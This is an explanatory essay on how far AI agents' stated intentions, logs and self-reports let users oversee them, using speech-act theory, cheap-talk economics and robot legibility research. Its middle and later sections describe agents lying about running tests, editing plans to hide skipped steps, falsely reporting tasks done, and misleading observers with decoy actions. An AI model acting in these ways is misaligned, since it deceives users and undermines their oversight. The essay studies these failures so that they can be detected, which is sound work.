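# Stated intent and legible action in language-model agents

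## Language-model agents, their logs and the idea of legible action

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. A language model alone produces only text, but with tools it can search the web, edit files, send email or run programs on someone's computer. People now give such agents whole jobs and come back later for the result. Because the agent is built on a language model, it can also describe to its user, in ordinary sentences, what it is about to do.

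Research on how people infer a machine's goals developed around machines that mostly didn't talk. People had to infer a robot's goal from its movements, and roboticists called movement that makes this easy *legible*. It is much less clear whether legible actions are useful when an agent can talk. That depends partly on how agents work and on what records they leave for a person to read.

### The agent loop

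*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most other agents follow the same pattern. The software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model as one long text, the prompt. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file, click, send or query. If the model makes a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a closing message.

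According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own." A tool call is a short text that names a tool and gives the details it needs. The developer's code reads that text and does the work, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's own servers. The model sees a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but not the code that runs in between. If a tool named "archive" deleted files and returned "done", the model could not tell from that exchange. Some newer agents don't have to wait for each result before continuing. With the asynchronous calls described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the model can keep reasoning or call other tools while one is still running, though the application still executes every call.

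Suppose an agent has access to a company's shared drive, and a user asks it to tidy the folder of last year's reports. A short run might go like this:

1. The model reasons that the folder may hold drafts as well as final versions, and that it should look before it changes anything.
2. It writes one line to the user: "I'll tidy up the old reports."
3. It requests the command `ls -l reports/2025`, which lists the files in the folder with their sizes and dates.
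4. The software runs the command and returns a list of 38 files.
5. The model requests `mkdir -p archive/2025`, and the software creates a new folder by that name.
6. The model requests `mv reports/2025/* archive/2025/`, which moves the files into the new folder. The command succeeds and prints nothing.
7. The model writes a closing message: "I've moved last year's 38 reports to archive/2025." It asks for no further tool, so the loop ends.

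The model carries no private memory from one step to the next. At step 6 it has the text of everything that came before because the software has sent that text again. Long jobs reach a limit on how much text the model can take in at once, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. An agent that writes its closing message after this replacement is working from a condensed version of its early steps.

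### Four records and who writes them

The run above leaves four records: reasoning text (step 1), an announcement of intent (step 2), an action log (steps 3 to 6) and a self-report (step 7). They can look alike on a screen, but they differ a good deal in who wrote them and for whom.

The model writes its reasoning text while it works out what to do, and doesn't address it to anyone in particular. Users rarely see this text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes and the reasoning model never receives. On Claude 5 and later models, the summary is off by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy for GPT-5.5, with raw reasoning withheld and a summary available on request. A user who opens a panel with a title like "thinking" is therefore usually reading a different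 model's summary of the reasoning.

An announcement of intent is a statement to the user, before acting, of what the agent will do or is trying to achieve. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* calls the most common kind a "preamble" and recommends that developers ask for one before any tool calls in a longer task. The preamble should acknowledge the request and state the first step in one or two sentences. The guide says that preambles make tool use easier to follow. It also says that they make the agent seem more responsive, without changing the underlying task, because users notice how long they wait for the first visible words. A model may therefore announce something mainly to make the wait feel shorter, and not necessarily to tell the user what it is trying to achieve.

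An agent can also announce its intentions through a tool call. Codex gives its model a planning tool, which the model calls to update its list of steps, just as it would call a tool to run a command. The action log includes these calls along with the rest, but their content is still the model's own statement of what it intends, and a reader should weigh it as one.

The action log is the record of tool calls and results that the surrounding software, not the agent, writes as the calls happen. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) treat the agent's stated plan and closing report as narration and compare both with the log. They count any visible reasoning text as part of the plan rather than as a fourth record. It could arguably be kept separate, since the agent tells its user the plan but not the reasoning.

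The model chose each command in the tidying run and wrote its wording, down to the new folder's name, but it does not control which commands are logged. If the model left the `mv` command out of its closing message, by oversight or otherwise, the log would still contain it, unless the agent interfered with the logging software. The log is therefore the natural record to check the others against. But it consists of requests and returned results, so it is only as informative as the tools are, and readers have to infer each command's purpose because the log does not record it.

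The self-report is the agent's own account, after acting, of what it did. A user who has stepped away from the screen often reads it first, and developers plan for this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests instructing the model to treat its final answer as the user's first look at the work, because the interface collapses the earlier updates once the final answer appears. This design is sensible for a busy reader, but it also hides the announcement just when the user could compare it with the self-report.

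Software needs labels to distinguish announcements from self-reports. "I'll tidy up the old reports" and "I've tidied up the old reports" differ only in tense, and both are messages from the model to the user. OpenAI has developers label each message, using "commentary" for updates along the way and "final_answer" for the finished reply, and warns that software may treat a preamble as the final answer if the label is missing. Some messages both announce and report. In an example from Anthropic, the model writes a short update just before it edits a file. The first sentence gives the fault it has confirmed, and the second gives the change it is about to make. The update appears in the part of the response that normally carries reasoning, so the position of a piece of text is a poor guide to which record it belongs to.

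A user's screen mixes statements of what the agent intends with records of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, list what current agents typically display: an overview of planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, references and, for agents that use a browser, screenshots. They call the whole display a trace. In Magentic-UI, the system they worked with, the user can edit the plan before it runs and must approve any irreversible action. Its screenshots show the browser at regular intervals. The planned steps beside them are statements of intent, and the browser may not have ended up where the plan specified.

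### Where legible action comes from

The idea of legible action comes from work on robots that share a workspace with people. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju) borrowed two techniques from animated film, anticipation and reaction. The robot shows some forethought before it acts and responds visibly when the task succeeds or fails, so that people can tell what it is doing and guess what comes next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gave the idea a mathematical form, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) developed it through the example of a robot and a person clearing a table together. As the robot reaches, the person tries to work out which object it is going for. If two objects are close together, a straight reach is efficient and is what anyone who knew the target would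 expect, but for much of the way it could be heading for either. A reach that swings out, away from the wrong object, makes the target clear earlier. This second motion is legible, meaning roughly that it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and correctly.

### An agent that can say what it is doing

A robot that can say "I'm getting the green cup" seems to have little reason to swing its arm out to signal its goal. *CoRI* (2025) applies this idea to robots that give people physical assistance, describing a system that puts the intent behind any planned motion into words. The robot needs no specially designed motion, and the person can still learn its intent if they miss a visual cue. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) is more cautious, noting that researchers do not know how different communication channels compare when they convey the same navigation intent, or how conflicts between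 channels affect people's predictions and trust.

For software agents, the case for relying on words looks even stronger. An agent working on a shared drive has no arm or gaze for people to watch. Its actions are commands that many users can't read, and it can easily write clear English. Perhaps for this reason, "legibility" often means something different here than it does in robotics. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an OpenAI document on governing agents that lists "legibility of agent activity" as a critical practice, and they treat it as a matter of transparent communication, or what developers should show the user. The roboticists' idea concerns which action the agent chooses. Even if a developer displays every command an agent runs, along with a neat summary, the user may still be unable to tell from the commands what the agent is trying to do.

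The tidying job shows how this can happen with nobody at fault. The agent might aim to archive last year's reports, as it did in the run above, or to delete them. Both are fair readings of "tidy", and an agent with either aim could believe it was doing what the user wanted. But the outcomes are very different for the user, who can retrieve an archived report later but can recover a deleted one only if somebody kept a copy.

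The announcement "I'll tidy up the old reports" is true whether the agent means to archive the reports or delete them. It mostly repeats the user's request, so she learns little from it except that work has begun. A preamble that states the first step, as OpenAI recommends, would not distinguish the two aims either, because "I'll start by listing the files" is also true in both cases. The agent may not have settled on an aim at that point, because it has not yet seen what is in the folder.

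The first command also doesn't show whether the agent plans to archive the files or delete them, since an agent with either plan would check what is there. The two action logs could be identical through the end of step 4. At step 5, one agent creates an archive folder and the other runs `rm -r reports/2025`, which removes the old folder and everything in it. The `rm` command shows that the agent aimed to delete the files, but by then it is too late for the user to object.

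The user could have found out sooner in either of two ways. The agent could have said more, for instance that it would move the reports to an archive and delete nothing, which would have helped if she read the message and the agent kept to it. Or the agent could have created the archive folder before listing the files, which would have taken almost no extra work. An empty archive folder is far from proof, since the agent could still delete the reports. But the software would have recorded the folder's creation before any report was moved.

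## What an announcement of intent commits an agent to

An agent's announcement can be a forecast or a commitment, and only a commitment obliges the agent to do what it announced. Agents make both in the same messages, often using "will" for each, so a reader has to tell them apart before checking whether an agent kept its commitments.

### Predictions, intentions and promises

Suppose a coding agent changes a function and writes, "The tests will probably fail." This is a prediction based on evidence, perhaps that several tests still call the old version of the function. Without such evidence, it would only be a guess. If the tests pass, the agent was wrong, or just unlucky given that it said "probably", but it hasn't broken a commitment.

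"I will run the tests" has the same grammar, but it expresses an intention. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished the two by how a speaker would justify them, with evidence for a prediction and a reason for acting for an expression of intention. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention*, a speaker has expressed an intention if it makes sense to ask "Why?", meaning "what is your reason for doing that?" Suppose the tidying agent writes, "I'm going to empty the old folder." If it would answer "Why?" by saying that the user wanted the space back, it has expressed an intention. If it could answer only that the move command happens to take everything, it has predicted a side effect.

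Anscombe's "Why?" test suits software because she thought it useless to explain intention by introspection, so the test can be applied without settling whether a language model has an inner experience of intending. The test's weakness is that the agent's answer to "Why?" is more text from the same model.

On Anscombe's account, an expression of intention can be false because the speaker is lying, or because the speaker means it and then doesn't do it. An agent is lying if it announces a test run after reasoning that it will skip the tests. It fails to do what it meant to if it intends to run them but moves on to another error and never comes back. The action log contains no test command in either case, so it doesn't show which one happened.

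When an agent's words and actions don't match, which one to correct depends on whether the words announced the action or reported it. In Anscombe's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is "in the man's performance", and it would be silly to fix it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter" and the man bought margarine, the detective should change his record. An agent's announcement is like the shopper's list, so a mismatch with the log points first to a mistake in the action. Its self-report is like the detective's record, so a mismatch with the log points to a mistake in the report.

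Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, used the same example to illustrate direction of fit. A statement is meant to match the world, while a promise commits the speaker to making the world match the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Anscombe was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens, by observing it and by intentionally doing it. It objects to a reading that grew up around direction of fit, on which she was contrasting beliefs with desires. The dispute matters little to someone checking an agent, because the same list needs correcting on either reading.

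An agent that can edit its own plan, as Codex can with its planning tool, is harder to check. If the agent deletes "run the tests" before it reaches that step, and tells the user that the project has no tests, it has revised the plan for a good reason. If it skips the step and then deletes it so that the plan matches the log, it is acting like a shopper who buys margarine instead of butter and changes the list at home. A reader who sees only the final plan can't tell which happened.

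A promise adds an obligation. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, gave nine conditions for a sincere promise with nothing wrong with it. Some of them concern language in general, such as that both parties understand it and that neither is acting in a play. The ones that matter most for agents are these:

- The speaker promises a future act of his own.
- The hearer wants it done, and the speaker believes that she does.
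- It isn't obvious to both of them that he would do it anyway.
- He intends to do it.
- He intends his words to put him under an obligation to do it.

An agent can fail to meet any of these conditions. It can't promise that a colleague will ring the user back, only that it will ask one to. A promise to delete drafts that the user wanted to keep is closer to a threat. Searle's example of promising the obvious is a happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week, which is likely to worry her more than comfort her. A user might react similarly if an assistant promised, unasked, not to email her reports to a competitor.

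On Searle's analysis, an insincere promise is still a promise, because the speaker takes responsibility for intending to keep it. People who doubt that language models intend anything can accept this and hold an agent to "I promise to run the tests before I merge" without a theory of what happened inside the model.

Few announcements are full promises. Searle points out in the *Taxonomy* that "announcing" describes only how something is said, so anyone who announces something must also be reporting, ordering, promising or the like. "I'll run the tests" is somewhere between a bare expression of intention and a promise. Treating it as a promise seems sensible when the user will rely on it, for example by releasing the software that afternoon.

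A proposed plan doesn't commit the agent to anything until the user approves it. In Magentic-UI, where the user can edit the plan before it runs, the agent breaks no promise if she rejects it. A proposed plan is still defective if it includes steps the agent can't take. It is also defective if it omits a step the user would have objected to, because she then approves less than the agent is going to do. Anscombe observed that a shopping list bears the same relation to what a man buys whether he wrote it himself, as an intention, or his wife gave it to him, as an order. Once approved, a plan is both the agent's intention and the user's order. The agent can drop a plain intention if it tells the user, but it should ask her before changing an approved plan.

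Running commentary, such as "Running the tests now" beside the command that runs them, leaves the agent almost no time to break its word. It is closer to a report than to a statement of intent, and it is false if no such command is under way. Commentary that shifts into the past tense needs closer checking, because "Tests passed" with no test command in the log is a false report, even if it looks like a progress update.

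### Promises an agent cannot keep

Searle did not make ability a separate condition of promising. He reasoned that anyone who intends to do something must think it possible, so requiring the intention was enough. A speaker can therefore sincerely promise something he can't do, as long as he doesn't know that he can't, but the person relying on him will still be let down.

Language-model agents are prone to promising later actions that they have no means to carry out. A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" often will not run again until the user next writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of action after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and handing back control. An empty commitment fails as soon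 as the agent makes it, so anyone who knows the setup can identify it from the reply alone, whereas catching a broken promise requires waiting to see what the agent does.

An agent may lack the means to do what it promises, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" but has no email tool. The promised act may also fall at a time when the agent won't be running, or be someone else's to perform, as when the agent says "A colleague will call you back" but has no way to contact a colleague. An agent that has the right tool still has to use it. Tang and colleagues call a promise "unanchored" when the agent could have fulfilled it with a tool call in the same turn but didn't make that call. They separately count replies that make no promise but falsely claim the job is done, such as "Reminder set" when no reminder exists.

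The study used 293 requests, some written for it and others collected, that invite a follow-up: reminders, alerts when something finishes, callbacks, later deliveries, and things to remember for next time. Models received each request in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added one capability to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff. In half the conditions, the model received only its instructions and the tool descriptions, which is how most developers configure agents. In the other half, it also received a short factual paragraph, which in the no-tool case began, "You run only when the user sends a message."

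With no tools and no such paragraph, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they had not in 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. It mostly told users plainly that it couldn't do what they asked, or explained how to arrange it themselves.

The 45.9% needs careful interpretation because every request in the set invites a promise, and the researchers wrote about half of them from templates. On requests drawn from real voice-assistant and customer-support data, the open-weight models failed about one time in four. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators thought were fine. If every such disagreement counts in the models' favour, the rate is at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies as well as the other models', so the gap between it and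 the small models is less certain than it looks. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, well under one in a thousand replies contained an empty promise after correction for false alarms, because hardly anyone asked a chatbot to do something later. Such requests are much more common with agents.

Tang and colleagues also tried three remedies. The factual paragraph cut failures to 25.0% where the agent had no tools, but where it had a scheduler, the failure rate stayed at about 15%. Telling a model that it won't run again tomorrow evidently doesn't prompt it to call the tool that would schedule another run. Explicit instructions never to promise what it had not scheduled removed most failures in the no-tool setup, but in the scheduler setup they raised the share of requests that models wrongly refused by 8.8 percentage points. The third remedy, in which the checker flagged bad replies and the same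 model rewrote them, worked best and caused fewer refusals. However, it never added a missing tool call, so the user got an honest answer but no reminder.

These figures cover only promises about what happens after the turn ends. The definition excludes "let me check that" followed by a tool call, and the study reports no rate for promises an agent should keep within minutes, such as "I'll run the tests." The same reasoning still applies to them. An agent with read-only access to the shared drive can't archive anything there, even if it says it will, and a developer could learn this from its permissions before it made any calls.

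When an agent promises something that a tool can do, the natural check is whether it made the tool call. If the agent writes "I'll remind you at nine" and the log contains a `create_reminder` call for nine o'clock, the user immediately has better evidence than the promise alone.

### When costless words carry information

An agent's stated intent tells the user nothing if the agent would have written the same sentence whatever it was going to do, even if it is able to keep its word. Economists study this under the name of cheap talk, meaning messages that don't by themselves change what anyone, including the sender, gains or loses. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) disagree both with colleagues who think such talk is never believable and with those who assume it always leads people to a good outcome.

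Their first example is Sally, who is applying to a company called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job that suits someone of high ability and an undemanding one that suits someone of low ability. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. Her message is *self-signalling*, meaning that she wants Rayco to believe it only if it is true. Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability even if hers were low, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* gives this as a standard case in which no message can be informative, because the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is.

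Sally's message is about a fact. An announcement of intent is about the speaker's own next move, and so there is a second test to apply. A message is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out. The game theorist Robert Aumann devised a game in which a message passes this second test and fails the first. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, sets it out with these payoffs, the sender's first in each pair:

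| | Other player plays A | Other player plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender plays A | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| Sender plays B | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both players do best if both play B, but a player who chooses B alone gets nothing. Suppose the sender says "I'll play B" and the other player believes it and plays B. The sender then gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But suppose she has already decided to play A because B is risky. She still wants the other player to choose B, since that gives her 8 instead of 7. She would say "I'll play B" whatever she meant to do, so the message isn't self-signalling, and Aumann concluded that it conveys no information about what she will do.

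Charness tested this with students in Barcelona, using three versions of the game. Without messages, they played B 35% of the time. When one player first sent a written message and then chose a move, those who announced B played it 94% of the time, and their partners nearly always trusted them. A liking for keeping one's word doesn't fully explain this result, because in a prisoner's dilemma, where breaking the promise always earns more, 80% of senders announced the cooperative move but 90% of all moves were uncooperative.

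The order of move and message mattered a great deal. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, and everyone knew it, B followed a B message only 52% of the time, and play was statistically indistinguishable from play without messages. Aumann's objection seems to hold when the speaker has already decided and is choosing what to say about it. An earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness also reports, found a weaker effect when both players sent messages at once. B rose from 19% to 42% of moves, although players announced it 81% of the time.

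It is hard to say whether a language-model agent decides what to do before or after it announces its intent. The announcement comes before the first tool call, but the agent may have already settled on the action in its reasoning text, which comes before the announcement. Results from students playing for about ten dollars also may not apply to models. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) found that some models in prisoner's dilemma games wrote conciliatory messages and then defected.

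The two tests still help in thinking about an agent's incentives, if "what the agent wants" means whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue. Suppose the tidying agent is trying to do what the user would approve of. If it plans to delete the reports, it has good reason to tell her, because she can then stop it from making a mistake. "I'll archive them" is therefore self-signalling, and she can believe it. Now suppose its training rewarded finishing jobs without interruption. Whether it planned to archive the reports or delete them, it would do better if she believed "I'll archive them" and left it to work. The sentence is just as easy to say in both cases, but in the second it gives her no evidence of what the agent plans to do.

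### The redundancy argument

Anyone who thinks that a talking agent needn't act legibly is relying on something like the following argument. It is a reconstruction that uses only the premises the conclusion needs.

1. Accuracy: the agent's statement matches its aim.
2. Follow-through: the agent acts on the statement.
3. Reading: the user understands the statement at the level of detail that matters to her, and in time to object.
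4. Sufficiency: when the first three hold, the agent's actions need reveal nothing more.

If all four are true, legible actions are redundant. This argument is stronger than the failures above might suggest. A sentence takes a second to write, whereas a legible action can mean extra work or a less efficient route, as when the robot arm swings wide of the wrong cup. Words are also far more precise than actions. "I'll archive the signed versions, leave the drafts alone and stop if anyone has edited a file this week" contains an exception and a condition that no gesture and few sequences of commands could convey.

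An agent can't show some goals through its actions. For example, it can say "I'll delete nothing", but it can't show this in advance, because even if it has deleted nothing so far, it may still delete something next.

Searle's example of a man who wants others to believe he is French shows a further advantage of words. The man could speak French all the time, dress in the French manner and cultivate French friends, or he could say, "I'm French." Telling people works because they recognise what he wants them to believe, but the performance stops working if they notice it, because they become suspicious. A user who realised that her agent had created an archive folder just to reassure her might reasonably wonder what else it did for show.

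A defender of the argument can also attribute most of the failures so far to the wording of the announcements, which can be fixed. Developers can ask for more specific announcements, tell the model what its setup allows, and rewrite the promises it can't keep. GPT-6.1 Sol already makes far fewer such promises than the small models do.

The premises are separate because each can fail on its own. Accuracy fails when the agent lies, or when it announces a definite aim before settling on one. In the second case, the accurate statement would be "I'll decide once I've seen the files." Follow-through fails at the outset if the promise is empty, and later if the agent forgets a test run it announced. "I'll tidy up the old reports" may be accurate, and the agent may act on it faithfully, but it fails on reading because it doesn't tell the user the one thing she needed to know. A clear announcement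 also fails on reading if she sees it only after the agent has deleted the files.

A statement of intent is not sufficient on its own, because it can be true, clear and timely without the user knowing that it is true. An agent that will keep its word and one that won't can both write "I'll archive them and delete nothing," and the user can't tell from that statement which agent she has. Sufficiency can seem almost true by definition because, if she knows the agent's aim and the agent does pursue it, she seems to have nothing left to learn from its actions.

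The defender can fairly reply that she doesn't need to be certain an agent will do what it says, just as she doesn't with a colleague. She only needs agents to keep their word often enough. Her argument then depends on how often they do, and on what she stands to lose when they don't. An agent that keeps its word nineteen times in twenty is probably reliable enough to move her reports, but far too unreliable to run `rm -r` on the only copy.

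## How actions reveal a goal to an observer

A user who can't tell whether an agent will do what it announced can still watch its actions. How much she learns about its goal depends on how many other goals would have led to the same actions. Roboticists have analyzed this in most detail for a robot arm reaching across a table, where the possible goals are a few objects and the action is the arm's path.

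### Predictable and legible motion

In their 2013 paper, Dragan and colleagues started from the inferences people make about each other when they work side by side. Someone who knows that a colleague wants coffee can infer from this goal that he will pour beans into the grinder. Someone who sees him pour the beans can infer from this action that he wants coffee. A robot's motion is *predictable* when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is *legible* when an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion.

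The word "legible" comes from handwriting, which Dragan and Srinivasa use to show how legibility and predictability differ. A person writes carefully when somebody else has to read the note, but friends who opened that person's diary would expect the usual scrawl, which is predictable but hard to read.

Predictable motion is also legible when only one goal could explain it, but if two cups are close together, a straight reach towards one could be for either.

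Quantifying this requires specifying what observers expect. Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficiency, which is measured by a cost function *C*. The simplest cost is path length, which makes the shortest path the most predictable.

### The legibility formula

Suppose an observer has seen a hand move from its start *S* to a point *Q* along a path ξ, and she has several possible goals in mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability she gives to a goal *G* is

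$$P(G\mid \xi)=\frac{P(\xi\mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'}P(\xi\mid G')\,P(G')}$$

Here *P(G)* is how likely she thought the goal was before the hand moved, and *P(ξ | G)* is how likely a hand heading for *G* is to start along that path. The sum runs over every goal she is considering, so the probabilities add up to one.

To find *P(ξ | G)*, the roboticists consider all the paths from *S* to *G* and work out what share of them, weighted by probability, begin with ξ. They assume that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, because an observer who expects the cheapest path wouldn't be astonished by a slightly longer one. Adding up infinitely many paths is difficult, so they approximate each sum using its cheapest path. The result is

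$$P(\xi\mid G)\propto \exp\bigl(-\beta\,[\,C(\xi)+V_G(Q)-V_G(S)\,]\bigr)$$

where *C(ξ)* is the cost so far, *V<sub>G</sub>(Q)* is the cheapest cost of going on from *Q* to the goal, and *V<sub>G</sub>(S)* is the cheapest cost of the whole trip from the start. The bracket is the wasted cost. If the hand is going to *G* and makes no more detours, it is how much longer the trip will be than it needed to be.

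The rationality parameter β sets how strictly the observer expects the agent to be efficient. The 2013 formula leaves it out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) includes it in the likelihood. At β = 0, the observer thinks every path is equally likely and learns nothing from watching. At a very high β, the observer rules out a goal if the agent's path is even slightly inefficient for reaching it.

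The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal *G\** over the whole trip, which lasts from time 0 to time *T*:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt},\qquad f(t)=T-t$$

The weight *f(t)* is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early. Roboticists still use this score. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) adopts it with path length as the cost and *T* − *t* as the weight. For an agent working on a user's files, it might be better for the weight to drop to zero at the first irreversible step, since the user can't act on anything she learns later.

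### A worked example

A hand starts at (0, 0), with one object at (1, 4) and another at (−1, 4). Each object is √(1² + 4²) = √17 ≈ 4.123 from the start. The hand is reaching for the object on the right. Cost is path length, β is 3, and the observer initially considers the two objects equally likely to be the target.

On the straight path, the hand is at (0.5, 2) halfway. On a bent path, it goes to (1, 2) and then straight up to the object. The observer's reasoning at those two points runs as follows:

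| | Straight path, at (0.5, 2) | Bent path, at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Length so far | √4.25 ≈ 2.062 | √5 ≈ 2.236 |
| Shortest way on to the right object | √4.25 ≈ 2.062 | 2.000 |
| Shortest way on to the left object | √6.25 = 2.500 | √8 ≈ 2.828 |
| Waste if going right | 4.123 − 4.123 = 0 | 4.236 − 4.123 = 0.113 |
| Waste if going left | 4.562 − 4.123 ≈ 0.438 | 5.064 − 4.123 ≈ 0.941 |
| Likelihood if going right | exp(0) = 1 | exp(−3 × 0.113) ≈ 0.713 |
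| Likelihood if going left | exp(−3 × 0.438) ≈ 0.268 | exp(−3 × 0.941) ≈ 0.059 |
| Probability of the right object | 1 / 1.268 ≈ 0.79 | 0.713 / 0.772 ≈ 0.92 |

The detour counts slightly against the right object, because a hand going there had no need to swing out, but it counts much more heavily against the left one. It raises the odds on the right object from less than 4 to 1 to about 12 to 1, while making the route only 2.7% longer (4.236 instead of 4.123). An observer who expects less efficient movement would be less sure in both cases. With β at 1, the probability of the right object is 0.61 for the direct route and 0.70 for the detour.

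If the hand moves at a steady speed, the legibility score for the whole trip is about 0.68 on the straight path and 0.75 on the bent one. According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a movement that communicates a goal has to be somewhat unexpected, so that the observer looks for an explanation, and the true goal has to provide one.

The same formula can also generate misleading paths. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* makes these paths as legible as possible for a decoy, so they head towards the wrong goal before curving round to the right one. In the example, the hand could go out through (−1, 2) and then cut across to the object on the right. Halfway along, the observer would assign the left object a probability of 0.92. This route is 23% longer than the straight one, compared with 2.7% for the legible path. Misleading the observer on this table therefore requires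 more movement than being legible, whereas writing a false announcement takes no more effort than writing a true one.

That difference comes from geometry and may not exist for software commands. An agent that means to delete last year's reports can create an empty archive folder as easily as one that means to keep them.

### Legible but surprising

The formula is flawed because it does not penalise a detour, however large. The cost of the path so far, *C(ξ)*, is the same whichever object the hand is going for, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. If the hand went out through (10, 2), its route would be nearly five times as long as the straight one. The formula would still give the right object a probability of 0.997, even though most people watching would think the arm had broken.

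Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much exaggeration is useful by showing people videos of a moving dot. They made seven paths to the same goal, each with a higher limit on inefficiency, and showed one to each of 320 people. Legibility rose with the limit, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and then guessed the goal. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and they believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The researchers therefore recommend optimising legibility only within a "trust region", where paths are efficient enough for the model of the observer to hold.

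The exaggerated path lacks *explicability*. Behaviour is explicable if it fits some model that the observer has of the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues measure explicability by how much probability the observer still gives her models after seeing the behaviour, allowing that she may not understand the agent at all, for instance because it has malfunctioned or has a goal she hasn't thought of.

In one example, an office robot can move down, left and right but never up. A manager believes it is fetching either coffee or the mail. The robot goes so far down the floor that it can no longer reach the mail. If those are the only two possibilities, it must be going for the coffee, so the route is fully legible. It is also inexplicable, because she wouldn't expect a robot fetching coffee to go that way, and she might wonder if it is doing something else, such as emptying the bin. Similarly, an agent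 that copied last year's reports to three separate drives before touching them would make it clear that it didn't mean to lose them, but the user might still be puzzled by the copying.

Behaviour can also be explicable without being legible. The tidying agent's first command, which listed the files, was like this.

Researchers don't all use these words in the same way. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018, *Explicability?*) call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects given a known goal, which is roughly what the 2013 paper calls predictable. They call a plan predictable only if the observer can foresee its remaining steps. If a robot has several equally short routes across a grid, all of them are explicable, but the observer can't tell which it will take until it commits to one. They also suspect that explicability will matter less as people get used to an agent's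 quirks, while legibility will stay useful. A user who knows her agent well may no longer be surprised by its habits, but she still needs to find out what it is currently doing.

### What people do with legible motion

Much of the later work optimises the formula without testing the results on human observers. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a system that can produce motion anywhere between deliberately ambiguous and highly legible, but they tested it only in simulation. A high score in simulation means that a path fits the observer model, which may or may not interpret motion as a person would.

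Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model online with 432 people. Their videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human hand reaching for one of two nearby objects, along either a predictable path or a legible one. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew which object it was. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and the type of path accounted for about 2% of the variation.

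Other participants pictured the motion they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the supposedly predictable path higher for the dot and the human hand, but not for HERB. Five more people, asked what they expected HERB to do, gave five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Their expectations didn't match the cost function in the formula, and each person seemed to have a different one in mind.

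This is a serious problem for applying the formula to software. Planning researchers have extended the definitions to sequences of discrete steps, but Chakraborti and colleagues note that the observer's expectations are then harder to assume. We can reasonably suppose that people expect a moving robot to take shorter paths, but their expectations about how a task should be done differ widely. Distance doesn't help an observer judge whether listing a folder twice is wasteful or careful, and a user who doesn't know the commands may have no expectations at all.

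The benefits of legible motion look larger when people have to act on what they infer. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the type of motion made no difference when the cups were far apart. The saving in total task time was too small to be statistically reliable, partly because some people who had guessed early looked back to check.

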